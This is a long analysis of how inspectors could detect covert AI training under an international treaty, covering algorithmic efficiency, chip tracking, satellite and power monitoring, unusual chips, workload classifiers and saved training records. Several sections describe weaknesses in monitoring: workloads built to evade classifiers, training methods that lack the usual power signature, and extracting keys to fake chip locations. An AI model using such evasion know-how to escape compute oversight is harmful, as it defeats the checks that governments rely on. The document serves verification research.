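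Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this second explanation. They trained small models with and without certain improvements and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same prediction error. Most improvements cut this computation by less than half. Combined with the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers, they cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even with generous allowances for untested innovations, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 estimate implies for the whole period.

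They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew as the error target got harder, from 7.9 times the LSTM's efficiency at an easy target to 29 times at a harder one. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, the total efficiency gain from all the innovations is about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and a better balance between model size and amount of data account for 88 per cent of this gain.

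If this is right, the past trend is a poor guide to what a covert programme could gain. Developers' computing budgets were growing about fourfold a year while researchers measured the trend, and some of the apparent progress came from using the same few ideas at larger scale. An agreement that stopped budgets from growing would remove that part. The measured gain also depends on the starting point. A series of ever larger modern models appears to gain about 63 per cent in efficiency each year when compared with LSTMs, but shows a constant twofold advantage when compared with ordinary transformers. A covert programme would start from transformers, so it could not repeat the gains made over LSTMs.

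The experiments were small, however. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, about 0.05% of the number Nemotron 3 Ultra uses for each token. Epoch AI's author, discussing an earlier version of the paper, objects that it extrapolates over five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test better data or post-training, and improvements in either might help small programmes just as much as large ones. Epoch AI's author notes that AI became more capable over the preceding year although training computation grew little, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

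For a programme trying to match an existing model, a tenfold gain within a few years looks plausible even on the cautious estimates. A hundredfold gain requires several more years of the same trend or heavy use of distillation. A thousandfold gain has much less support, at least for a programme trying to surpass existing models while everyone's computing is capped. It would probably take a new method at least as important as the transformer.

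### What does it cost to find a better method?

Discovering a method can take far less computing than using it in a large training run. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, on one machine with eight chips. A single H100, a much newer chip, could repeat them all in 28 hours at 40 per cent of its peak speed. The example run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is more than ten million times larger.

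*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) is the source of both the transformer figure and Scher's figure of fewer than eight H100s for about half of the innovations in two leading models. Barnett listed 36 innovations in pre-training and used the original papers to estimate the computation and hardware each one required. Nine took almost no computation, because they only rearrange the same arithmetic so that it runs faster. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a way of spreading training over many chips, required the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

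Barnett concludes that limits on computing alone are unlikely to dramatically slow the discovery of better methods. He adds that export controls probably won't either, because the countries they target already have enough chips for this kind of research.

But the computation used per innovation, excluding innovations that took almost none, grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continued until 2028, the median innovation would take around 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's Strict Threshold, and the median hardware would be about 1,000 H100s. However, researchers may have used more computation simply because they had more, and Barnett expects that scarcity would make them use it more sparingly and look for different kinds of improvement.

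His figures also leave out dead ends and much of the later testing at scale, which can take far more computing. Scher warns that small tests can favour ideas that scale poorly, but they can also miss good ones. Epoch AI's author points out that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time, yet such training became very important for larger models. A small laboratory could therefore discard an idea that would have worked at a larger scale.

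Suppose a programme is looking for a method with E = 100, so that its final run would take 5 × 10^24 FLOP. If it has to test 20 candidates at a tenth of that scale, the tests take 10^25 FLOP, twice as much as the final run. With 1,450 H100s, the whole project would then take 300 days, compared with 100 days for the final run alone. Finishing the whole project in 100 days would take about 4,300 H100s.

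A programme can avoid the computing needed to search for a new design by copying a published or stolen method. But inspectors can read publications too, so they can usually prepare for published methods. A programme that wants a design unknown to inspectors has to do most of the search itself, unless it finds a neglected idea in the existing literature or steals one that its owner has kept secret.

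### The argument from the brain

The most ambitious argument for a very large efficiency gain starts from the human brain. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that about 10^15 FLOP per second might be enough to match what a brain does, which is roughly the peak speed of one H100. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so at that rate a human upbringing and education would take about 10^24 FLOP, which corresponds to E = 500 in the example above. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, argued in June 2025 that a future method could need very little computing. If he is right, the first programme to discover such a method could be far too small for inspectors to detect by looking for data centres.

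The argument shows that a physical system can learn what people learn without a large data centre, but it is much weaker as an estimate of what a programme would need. Brains do not perform floating-point operations, so any conversion is uncertain, and so is the resulting estimate. If the brain's equivalent rate is 10^17 FLOP per second, an upbringing comes to 10^26 FLOP and the saving shrinks to a factor of five. If it is 10^13, an upbringing comes to 10^22 FLOP, which is the draft treaty's Monitored Threshold.

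The sum also leaves out the computation needed to search for a workable design. Evolution shaped the structure of a newborn's brain and its ways of learning over a very long period. A programme would have to discover these or copy them from biology. It could test many ideas in short runs, but if it needed 500 full-length attempts, it would use as much computation as the conventional run it was trying to avoid.

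No one has demonstrated a way to get from 10^24 FLOP of computation to everything an educated adult can do. That amount is not tiny by recent standards, since DeepSeek-R1 took only about four times as much. The brain gives verifiers a good reason not to assume that large data centres will always be necessary, but they can't use it to predict when large data centres will stop being necessary.

### Is a small programme dangerous if others have far more computing?

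If everyone's methods become ten times as efficient, a covert programme with a hundredth of its rivals' computing will still have a hundredth, and will probably remain behind them. It may even fall further behind if large training runs benefit most from new methods, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest.

But some capabilities are dangerous regardless of what others have. Epoch AI gives the example of a model good enough to help novices develop biological weapons. If efficiency improves quickly, novices can soon afford to train such a model themselves. This danger grows as methods improve, even if the covert programme never catches up with anyone.

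The two kinds of danger lead to different policies. *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, published in July 2026, concentrates on relative danger. It recommends a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China place nearly all AI chips in data centres that both can inspect, then let AI advance under a shared and gradually rising limit. One branch of the scenario includes a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 0.25 per cent of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029, about half of which are used for AI research.

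Its designers are themselves quite uncertain about that share. In a discussion under a companion post to the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* on open research questions, a reader quotes an estimate from the scenario's supporting documents that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could secretly acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing. The reader gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, three times the figure in the scenario, although this does not account for the chance that someone later detects the project.

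The AI Futures Project guesses that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, would take about six times as long with a tenth of the computing for research. If the same factor applied again at a hundredth, it would take about 36 times as long. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, reports in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that a project with 1.5 per cent of existing chips would need more than a decade. The plan's designers hope that the open projects will have solved the main safety problems by then.

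The same covert project is very large in absolute terms. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 500,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, more than three times the example run, even with no gain in efficiency. The project is tolerable in the scenario only because everyone else has far more computing power.

A halt like the one in MIRI's draft treaty cannot rely on legal projects staying ahead of a covert one, because legal projects would stop advancing too. The AI Futures Project wants legal computing to grow while governments restrict progress in algorithms, since a covert project can obtain leaked algorithms more easily than chips. It also asks whether governments could encourage methods that work well only at large scale, which would help legal projects and be of little use to hidden ones. Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, calls the extra legal computing "dry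 tinder", because governments or companies could quickly use it for dangerous research if the agreement collapsed.

One reader objected to the plan on the grounds that, if a brain needs only 10^15 operations a second, a project with more than a million H100-equivalents could simulate one at 100 times normal speed and give it 25 years of experience in three months. The reply was that the open projects would have far more computing for the same purpose. That answers the worry about relative danger, but not the worry that a single uncontrolled system of this kind would be a catastrophe.

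Alexander accepts that the approach has a time limit. Once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, he writes, an agreement between countries that don't trust each other becomes impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Governments could lower the legal thresholds as methods improve, but they would still have to find the machines. If the computation needed kept falling threefold each year, it would take a little over eight years before 16 H100s could complete the example run in 100 days. If it fell sixfold each year, it would take about five years.

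## Can the hardware and buildings of a hidden programme be found?

Verifiers can track AI chips from the factory to their owners, or look for the buildings where the chips run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend doing both but expect tracking chips to be more reliable, partly because a secret data centre may be hard to spot.

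American export controls have given researchers several years of practice at tracing chips, and open-source analysts have been mapping AI data centres. No one has yet tried either method against a treaty violator, but the results so far give a rough idea of how much a verifier would miss.

### Following the chips

A verifier would start counting AI chips at the factory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and executives quoted by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) call its limited capacity a bottleneck for their expansion plans. A verifier with access to TSMC's records would know about most new chips before anyone could install them.

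The next step is to match production with sales, shipments and buyers' declarations. Inspectors then visit the data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to check that none leave. For chips already sold, the AI Futures Project would use the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and look for the giant data centres that hold most of the stock. The project expects to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips this way, according to *Introducing Plan A*.

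Such a count could detect missing chips however small the facility that holds them. It could reveal that a single server is missing, though not where it went. But because the total is so large, even a small percentage error could leave many chips uncounted. The estimate quoted under *Additional research for Plan A* is that China might secretly acquire 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing. Of Plan A's 200 million H100-equivalents, that would be between 200,000 and 2.8 million. The example training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP needs 145,000, so a count that was 99.9 per cent complete could still miss enough chips for it.

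Export controls have done much worse. In a working paper for CNAS (2025), Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Some of their evidence came from 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, although CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI used indictments and press investigations to find evidence of nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its median estimate for all smuggling is 660,000, about a third of China's computing capacity, so more than half of that figure is inferred rather than documented.

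A treaty would probably produce a better count than export controls do, because Chinese authorities would have to help with it. Under export controls, buyers in China have no duty to report anything to the US government or to admit its inspectors.

Customs and purchase records can show where to look. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests watching for regions that import far more AI hardware than their declared data centres need. The paper does not estimate the smallest import surge that analysts would notice, and the method does not cover chips that a country makes and uses itself.

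Even a perfect count of chips would not reveal who uses them. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, and that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained language models in South-East Asian data centres. These arrangements are legal. Tencent's chips are equivalent to roughly 34,000 H100s, which at 40 per cent of their peak speed could pass the draft treaty's Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP in less than a day. A verifier would therefore need the cloud provider's customer records as well as the location of the chips.

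### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would require owners to report when they acquire, transfer or scrap a chip. A location check would let the verifier test some of those reports remotely. The chip contains a secret cryptographic key. A server at a known place sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so:

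distance ≤ speed of light × delay / 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. It is probably much closer, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and rarely take a straight route. Several servers in different places can narrow down the area. A chip could delay its answer to seem farther away, but it could not seem nearer than it is. The check can therefore confirm that a chip is still in the right region, though it can't identify the building.

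In principle the method works for a single chip, but only if the chip has the feature. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the secret key could fake the location. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, writes that current hardware lacks the necessary mechanisms, and that owners could add them later only to chips with suitable firmware. The method would therefore miss older chips for as long as they were useful. Once most chips had the feature, a large group that stopped responding would itself alert the verifier.

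### Looking for the buildings

The best public evidence on finding buildings comes from Epoch AI's database of AI data centres. Its *Methodology* describes how analysts start from news reports, company announcements and building permits, then examine satellite images. Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling equipment outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. In one case, after reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, the analysts searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

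They then estimate the site's computing power from its cooling:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that the computers and their supporting equipment use, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Dividing IT power by the power that one chip and its share of the server use gives the number of chips. At a Google site in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit implied. Epoch AI thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. The method depends on identifying the equipment correctly. When the analysts mistook one type of cooler for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they got an impossible 1.5 GW.

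Satellites are especially good at following construction. The Federation of American Scientists tested this at a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. According to its *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, construction yards were visible in May 2024, five months before the developer announced the project. In April 2025 the developer said the steel structures were complete, but an image taken that month showed even the foundations were unfinished.

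Finding an unknown site is much harder, and FAS considers satellite images poorly suited to it. Its study covers sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings without the usual outward signs. Epoch AI estimates that its own database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. It says that sites below 100 MW could make up a significant share of the rest. Some larger sites are also hard to spot. Amazon's standard design, for example, can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. An earlier survey, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), estimated that its list of more than 500 systems included only 10 to 20 per cent of those that existed.

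These percentages are not detection rates. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, mostly in the United States, so it never looked for much of the capacity missing from its database. A government with its own satellites could search more thoroughly. But most owners of the sites in the database were not hiding them, and many had announced them or applied for permits.

Even a reliable 100 MW limit would be very coarse for a treaty. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* lists that site at 151,000 H100-equivalents and 133 MW of IT power. At the same ratio, a 100 MW site would have about 114,000 H100-equivalents and could pass the Strict Threshold in six hours. The example run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would need about 130 MW, just above the limit, if it used such modern chips for 100 days. With a tenfold gain in efficiency, it would need 13 MW.

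### Heat and electricity

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, whatever program it runs. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising because the heat from a large data centre is hard to mask. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell whether a known site is operating. Neither source gives the minimum size at which an unknown site could be detected. Small sites are hard to detect by day because full sunlight delivers about 10 MW to a hectare of ground, 50 times the heat output of a 0.2 MW cluster. Night images avoid that problem, but many factories and ordinary data centres are also warm at night.

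Grid data allow a more direct, though rough, estimate of how much computing a site could do. Verifiers can divide the electricity that reaches the site by the energy a chip needs for each operation. Wasil and colleagues caution that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates coarse power monitoring as ready to use but points out that no published study gives its rate of false alarms. Verifiers also can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation by power use alone.

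The electricity use that might reveal a training run can be small. According to Ansari, training BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. That is the demand of about 150 American homes, by the ratio in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Yet training BLOOM took around 4 × 10^23 FLOP, 40 times the draft treaty's Monitored Threshold.

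| Method | Smallest facility it could find | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips from factory to owner | No minimum in principle | A tiny error in the world total is enough for a large project |
| Customs and purchase records | No established figure | No record of chips made and used in one country |
| Registry with location checks | One registered chip | Unregistered and older chips |
| Satellite images | About 50–100 MW | Works best when analysts already have a lead |
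| Thermal images | No established figure | Sunlight and other warm buildings |
| Grid data | No established figure; large sites only | Other heavy users of electricity |

A warm building or an unexplained power line is a reason to inspect. Baker and colleagues also suggest checking the design of declared data centres, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do for nuclear facilities, to make sure the centres have no hidden rooms. This could be a large task. The *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the American think tank SCSP, cites a Chinese count of more than 250 AI data centres built or announced in China by mid-2024.

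A developer can also spread training over many small sites, which is somewhat less efficient but leaves no single large building to find. To counter this, Rahman recommends a chip registry with location checks, challenge inspections (visits at short notice), rewards for whistleblowers, and limits on both the memory and speed of unregistered clusters. He estimates that the memory limit would make an illicit run of 10^25 FLOP about 50 per cent more expensive. He expects the registry to be highly effective against private groups and moderately effective against states.

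Whistleblowers could help expose a dispersed project because it needs more people. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* notes that technicians would have to visit every site, and the project could not guarantee that all of them would keep quiet. However, Baker and colleagues concede that if training over thousands of consumer devices became highly effective, it would undermine the verification layers that focus on AI chips.

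### Ordinary processors and Chinese AI chips

Chip tracking works only if verifiers know which chips to count. Scher and Thiergart expect an agreement to follow American export controls, which classify only some chips as AI chips.

General-purpose processors, the kind that run ordinary computers, would mostly be among the rest. They can do the same arithmetic as AI chips, but more slowly. In 2024 a Japanese team released Fugaku-LLM, a language model with 13 billion parameters it had trained on 13,824 of the Fugaku supercomputer's processors. Training on 380 billion tokens took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, three times the Monitored Threshold. Together, those processors had roughly the peak speed of 190 H100s.

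China's Sunway supercomputer, which uses Chinese-designed processors, went further in a 2022 test of a training system called BaGuaLu, working on a model with 14.5 trillion parameters at about 10^18 operations a second. The test demonstrated speed and did not produce a useful finished model. But at that rate the machine would reach the Strict Threshold in 12 days, so a verifier should count the largest supercomputers whatever kind of processor they contain. These machines are few, large and usually well known. Building a new one generally requires an advanced chip factory, although not always the most advanced.

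Chinese AI chips work in much the same way as Nvidia's. Going by Rahman's figures, one Huawei Ascend 910C is equivalent to about 0.6 H100s, and the older 910B to about 0.3. In April 2025 Huawei described Pangu Ultra, a 135-billion-parameter model that it trained on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. That training comes to about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the Strict Threshold.

These chips also need advanced factories, but those factories are increasingly Chinese. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Huawei's founder told President Xi in February 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies in an effort to make China over 70 per cent self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. TSMC's records would not include the output of these Chinese factories, so a treaty would need inspectors there, and the location checks would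 have to work on Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's.

### Chips that compute differently

Neuromorphic chips imitate some features of the brain. In many of them, artificial neurons stay idle until their combined inputs reach a threshold, then send a brief pulse to their neighbours. Each neuron's memory sits beside it, so the chip uses little energy to move data. Intel's Hala Point, built in 2024 from 1,152 such chips, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and draws at most 2.6 kilowatts. In 2025 researchers adapted a 370-million-parameter language model to the same kind of chip. IBM's NorthPole also puts memory next to computation but doesn't use pulses, and in 2025 IBM ran an 8-billion-parameter language model on a rack of 288 NorthPole cards. Intel made its chips with one of its most advanced processes at the time, while NorthPole needs only an older 12-nanometre process.

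Optical processors do arithmetic with light. They encode numbers in a light beam, pass it through components that change it according to the model's weights, and read the result with sensors. In 2025 the American company Lightmatter reported that its processor could run an image-recognition network, the small language model BERT and a program that plays Atari games. The light has a wavelength of more than 1,000 nanometres, so the optical parts are large by chip standards and older factories can make them. But the processors also need conventional chips to convert electronic data into light and back.

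Analog in-memory computing stores each weight as the conductance of a tiny device, meaning how easily current flows through it. If Vᵢ is the voltage on input wire i, and Gᵢⱼ the conductance between that wire and output wire j, the current on the output wire is:

Iⱼ = Σᵢ Gᵢⱼ × Vᵢ

This is the multiplication and addition that neural networks rely on, and the circuit does it in one step without moving the weights. However, the results are noisy, and the stored values can drift. In 2023 IBM ran a speech-recognition model with 45 million weights on five such chips, made with a 14-nanometre process. The American company Mythic has used a 40-nanometre process, which is old enough that chips made with it fall outside the draft treaty's definition of an AI chip.

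Thermodynamic computing uses random fluctuations that other computers have to suppress. Engineers set the connections in a circuit so that its noise follows a chosen probability distribution, and each reading of the circuit gives a random sample from that distribution. This could suit AI models that generate images from random noise. Thermodynamic computing is the least mature of the four technologies. The companies Normal Computing and Extropic both reported results in 2025. Normal Computing used eight connected circuits to draw samples and invert small matrices, while Extropic relied largely on simulations to predict how well larger chips would generate simple images. Such circuits do not inherently need the most advanced chip factories.

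These demonstrations date from 2023 to 2025, so the hardware could do at least this much by late 2026. But they are very far from frontier training. The largest ran an existing model with 8 billion parameters, whereas Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion. Training is also harder for analog hardware than inference, because it requires a huge number of small, accurate changes to the weights. If a programme trained its model on ordinary AI chips and used unusual ones only to run it, the usual methods could still detect the training.

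A count of AI chips would probably miss all four, and most of them have no agreed value in H100-equivalents. A factory might even record an analog chip as a memory device or a sensor. This matters little at present because so little of this hardware exists. A registry could easily add the known manufacturers while there are still only a handful.

### Which signals survive a change of hardware?

Electricity use and heat survive any change of hardware, but both shrink as efficiency improves. The average power that a training run needs is:

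P = C / (E × h × T)

As before, C is the computation a conventional method would take, E the efficiency gain of the new method and T the time. The new term, h, is the number of useful operations the whole facility performs per joule. On H100s, a method ten times as efficient cuts the example run's power from about 200 MW to 20 MW. Hardware ten times as efficient as H100s would cut it further, to 2 MW, far below what satellite analysts can expect to find. Because the two gains multiply, unusual hardware is more worrying in combination with a better method than on its own.

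Published efficiency figures for new chips can exaggerate this effect because they often cover only part of the work. Suppose that multiplication accounts for 80 per cent of a system's energy use and a new device reduces that to zero. Memory, communication and conversion between analog and digital signals still use the other 20 per cent, so total consumption falls by a factor of only five.

Cooling and construction roughly follow power use, so a more efficient programme needs fewer chillers and a smaller building, and may not need its own substation. Factory output depends instead on how many chips the programme needs. A chip that saves energy by working slowly would make the data centre harder to find but would require a larger production run, so verifiers should watch both data centres and chip factories.

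### Does a new kind of chip need a visible industry?

Scaling up an unusual chip would take more than a laboratory, since someone has to design it, make and test several versions, mass-produce it and write software for it. There are few leading factories, and they depend on specialised machines from very few suppliers. Such an industry is visible. Huawei's founder, for example, openly discusses China's effort to build its own supply chain. But outsiders can know that a factory exists without knowing how many chips it makes.

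Older factories are the main exception. They make chips for cars, appliances and industrial machinery, and FAS's *Winning the Next Phase of the Chip War* described China's growing share of this production in 2024. A hidden programme could order unusual chips from a legitimate factory that nobody monitors for AI, and the order could be a small part of the factory's output.

Making conventional digital chips with older manufacturing processes makes the data centre easier to find. Nvidia's V100, a 12-nanometre chip from 2017, has about an eighth of the H100's speed and uses more than three times as much energy per operation. The example run would need about 1.1 million of them. At roughly 60 chips per silicon wafer, before allowing for defects, that is 19,000 wafers, which a large factory could process in about a month. But the data centre would draw nearly 700 MW and be among the five largest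 in Epoch AI's database. Even older processes would make it easier still to find.

An older factory is therefore useful to a covert programme only if the chip gets its efficiency from something other than small transistors. Analog and optical chips might do that. If one of them could train large models efficiently, the claim that a new chip needs a visible industry would no longer hold, because existing factories could make it without looking any different. None of the demonstrations described here comes close to training at that scale. Verifiers could prepare by inspecting older factories too and asking what any large order of unfamiliar chips is for.

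## Can inspectors recognise an unfamiliar kind of training on computers they monitor?

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they still have to work out how its chips are being used, because the same H100s can run a chatbot, simulate the weather or train a forbidden model. If the site is declared, its owner will have given some account of that use.

Inspectors can check that account in two ways. They can try to infer what kind of job is running from outward signs, such as power use, or they can test the declaration itself, for example by rerunning part of the declared program to see whether it gives the recorded result. Inferring the job from outward signs requires knowing what different kinds of job look like, so unconventional designs weaken this method more.

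### Classifying workloads

An AI chip constantly measures its own power use, temperature and memory use. A workload classifier is a program that uses these readings to label the job the chip is running. Its developers train it on jobs whose labels they already know.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) ran an early public test, described in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, to help data centres run efficiently rather than to catch cheats. Their data cover 3,430 jobs, each training one of 26 versions of well-known networks for images, language or graphs, with seven kinds of reading from every chip. Given 60 seconds of readings from the middle of a job, a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, identified the right version up to 93 per cent of the time. With the first 60 seconds, its best result was 83 per cent, possibly because most jobs begin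 by loading data in much the same way.

Readings like these evidently carry a lot of information about a network's architecture. But the classifier chose from only 26 answers, and every test job matched one of them.

Whether a chip is training a model at all matters more to a verifier. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested this with 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop processor to the B200. They repeatedly took nine readings a second apart and trained a random forest to separate training from inference and from work unrelated to AI. It was right 98.2 per cent of the time, catching 98.9 per cent of the training and wrongly flagging 3.06 per cent of the other work.

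The researchers also spent five rounds writing training jobs intended to evade their own classifier, improving it after each round. They sorted these jobs into 20 families. To imitate an evader with a new idea, they trained the classifier on all but one family and tested it on the one left out. Average accuracy was 95.2 per cent, or 92.2 per cent when they included jobs written with knowledge of earlier classifiers. Accuracy was below 90 per cent for five families, and ranged from 43 to 87 per cent on the hardest unexpected workloads. Jobs that used several chips at once were much easier to detect. The classifier caught at least 99.6 per cent of them, although no test used more than eight chips.

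This is good evidence about unexpected disguises but weak evidence about unexpected learning methods. The ordinary training runs that Rahman and Tajdari list are conventional, such as image recognition, GPT-2 and the further training of existing language models. Their classifier also relies on the fact that backpropagation's backward step takes about twice as much arithmetic as its forward step, which leaves a mark on a chip's energy use. Evolution strategies have no backward step, and nobody appears to have published a test of whether a classifier like this one would recognise them.

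A classifier trained on too few kinds of chip can also make mistakes on unfamiliar hardware. A classifier trained on one type of data-centre chip was usually more than 90 per cent accurate on another, but one trained on consumer chips often fell below 50 per cent on data-centre chips. Rahman and Tajdari report that a classifier trained on a representative range of chips can detect training on a new model of chip without further examples. But all their chips came from Nvidia, and a chip that computes with light or analog currents may not produce comparable readings.

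The readings come from the monitored chip, so the method also needs hardware that stops the owner from altering them. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes an alternative in which the verifier attaches its own current probe to a chip's power supply, but notes that identification becomes harder when the operator is trying to mislead the verifier. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) examines timing and memory measurements that do not depend on trusted firmware, the software built into a chip. These measurements mainly indicate how heavily someone is using the chip, which is useful whatever the AI design but doesn't identify the job.

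Scher and Thiergart expect classification from outside readings to be difficult against a determined state. They think it would be more feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because the inspectors could then collect correctly labelled examples from the site they were monitoring. They find a limit on connections like the one in the draft treaty most promising, for example 128 chips with fast links to one another but only a slow link to everything else. Evolution strategies would weaken this limit too if they became competitive.

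### Why must a classifier be able to answer "unknown"?

A classifier divides all possible readings into regions, one for each label, so it gives any new reading one of those labels, however little the reading resembles its training examples. If Tang's classifier received readings from a 27th kind of network, it would label them as one of the 26 kinds it was trained on.

Inspectors can't rely on a confidence score to flag an unfamiliar kind of training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives a probability that a job is training, and inspectors can choose how high it must be before they act. But the probability depends on whether the job is more like the classifier's examples of training or its examples of other work, and a job that resembles none of them can still score 99 per cent or 1 per cent.

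A classifier can label a job "unknown" only if it separately measures how far the job is from all the jobs it was trained on. It then refers any job beyond a set distance to a person. Rahman and Tajdari mention similar earlier work that used readings from more than 30 AI models to detect abnormal behaviour without labelled examples. Inspectors would still have to choose the distance. If it is short, they will have to examine many harmless new programs, and if it is long, unfamiliar training will be classified as something known.

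The answer "unknown" also helps only when an unfamiliar job produces unfamiliar readings. If a new learning method used power and memory the same way as ordinary inference, no choice of distance would separate the two, and inspectors would need a different kind of evidence.

### How many alarms would be real?

Even an accurate classifier gives mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Let p be the share of workloads that break the rules, d the share of those that the classifier detects, and a the share of legitimate workloads that it wrongly flags. Then:

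share of flags that are real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × a)

Suppose 1 workload in 10,000 is illicit, the detection rate is 90 per cent and the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent. Among 10,000 workloads, inspectors can expect 0.9 correct flags and about 100 false ones, so about 1 flag in 112 is correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009 per cent.

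If violations were equally rare, about 1 flag in 310 would be correct at the rates Rahman and Tajdari measured. In their tests, more than 97 per cent of flags were correct, largely because well over half of the runs were training. Their classifier also detects only whether a job is training, so at a site where some training is legal, inspectors would have to investigate further to find out whether a correctly flagged job broke any rule.

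Applying a second test with the same error rates to the flagged jobs would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first test's, leaving about 0.8 real flags and one false one. But a legitimate program of a new kind could easily set off both tests for the same reason. Watching for longer may not help much either. When Rahman and Tajdari extended the readings from 5 seconds to 30, accuracy rose only from 98.15 to 98.21 per cent, which suggests that most of the remaining errors come from the nature of the job rather than random noise.

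The harm from false alarms depends on what follows a flag. 100 false alarms in 10,000 jobs may be tolerable if each flag leads to an automatic request for the job's code, but that is far too many if each leads to an accusation between governments. Cankaya warns in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, that an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation. Cankaya calls for both sides to agree in advance on a procedure for investigating anomalies, with more disclosure at each stage.

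### Saved training records

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training that doesn't begin with recognising it. (Chinchilla was a language model built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind.) The protocol works as follows:

1. From time to time, firmware on each AI chip records a hash of the model weights in the chip's memory. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. Any change to the data changes the hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the data.
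2. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, including the code, the training data, the settings and regular copies of the partly trained model.
3. Inspectors select chips at random, read the stored hashes and require the owner to match each one to a transcript.
4. They re-run parts of the transcript on trusted machines to check that the model really changes in the way the transcript shows.
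5. Verifiers also track chips from the factory, so that an owner can't simply train on chips that nobody knows about.

A hash that matches no transcript is evidence of undeclared work. Inspectors don't need to know what the weights are for or how the owner produced them, so the protocol depends much less on the design than a classifier does.

Its strength depends partly on how many chips the inspectors sample. If a fraction f of the chips took part in a forbidden run, a randomly chosen chip has a probability of 1 − f of being innocent. The chance that a sample of n chips includes at least one offender is therefore:

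P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 per cent of a facility's chips were used for the training inspectors are looking for, a random sample of 300 chips would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The total number of chips barely matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so inspectors could learn about as much from 300 chips in a facility of a million as in one of 100,000.

But a more efficient method uses fewer chips, which makes them harder for inspectors to find. In the table, the example run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP lasts 100 days and takes place in a facility with 145,000 H100s.

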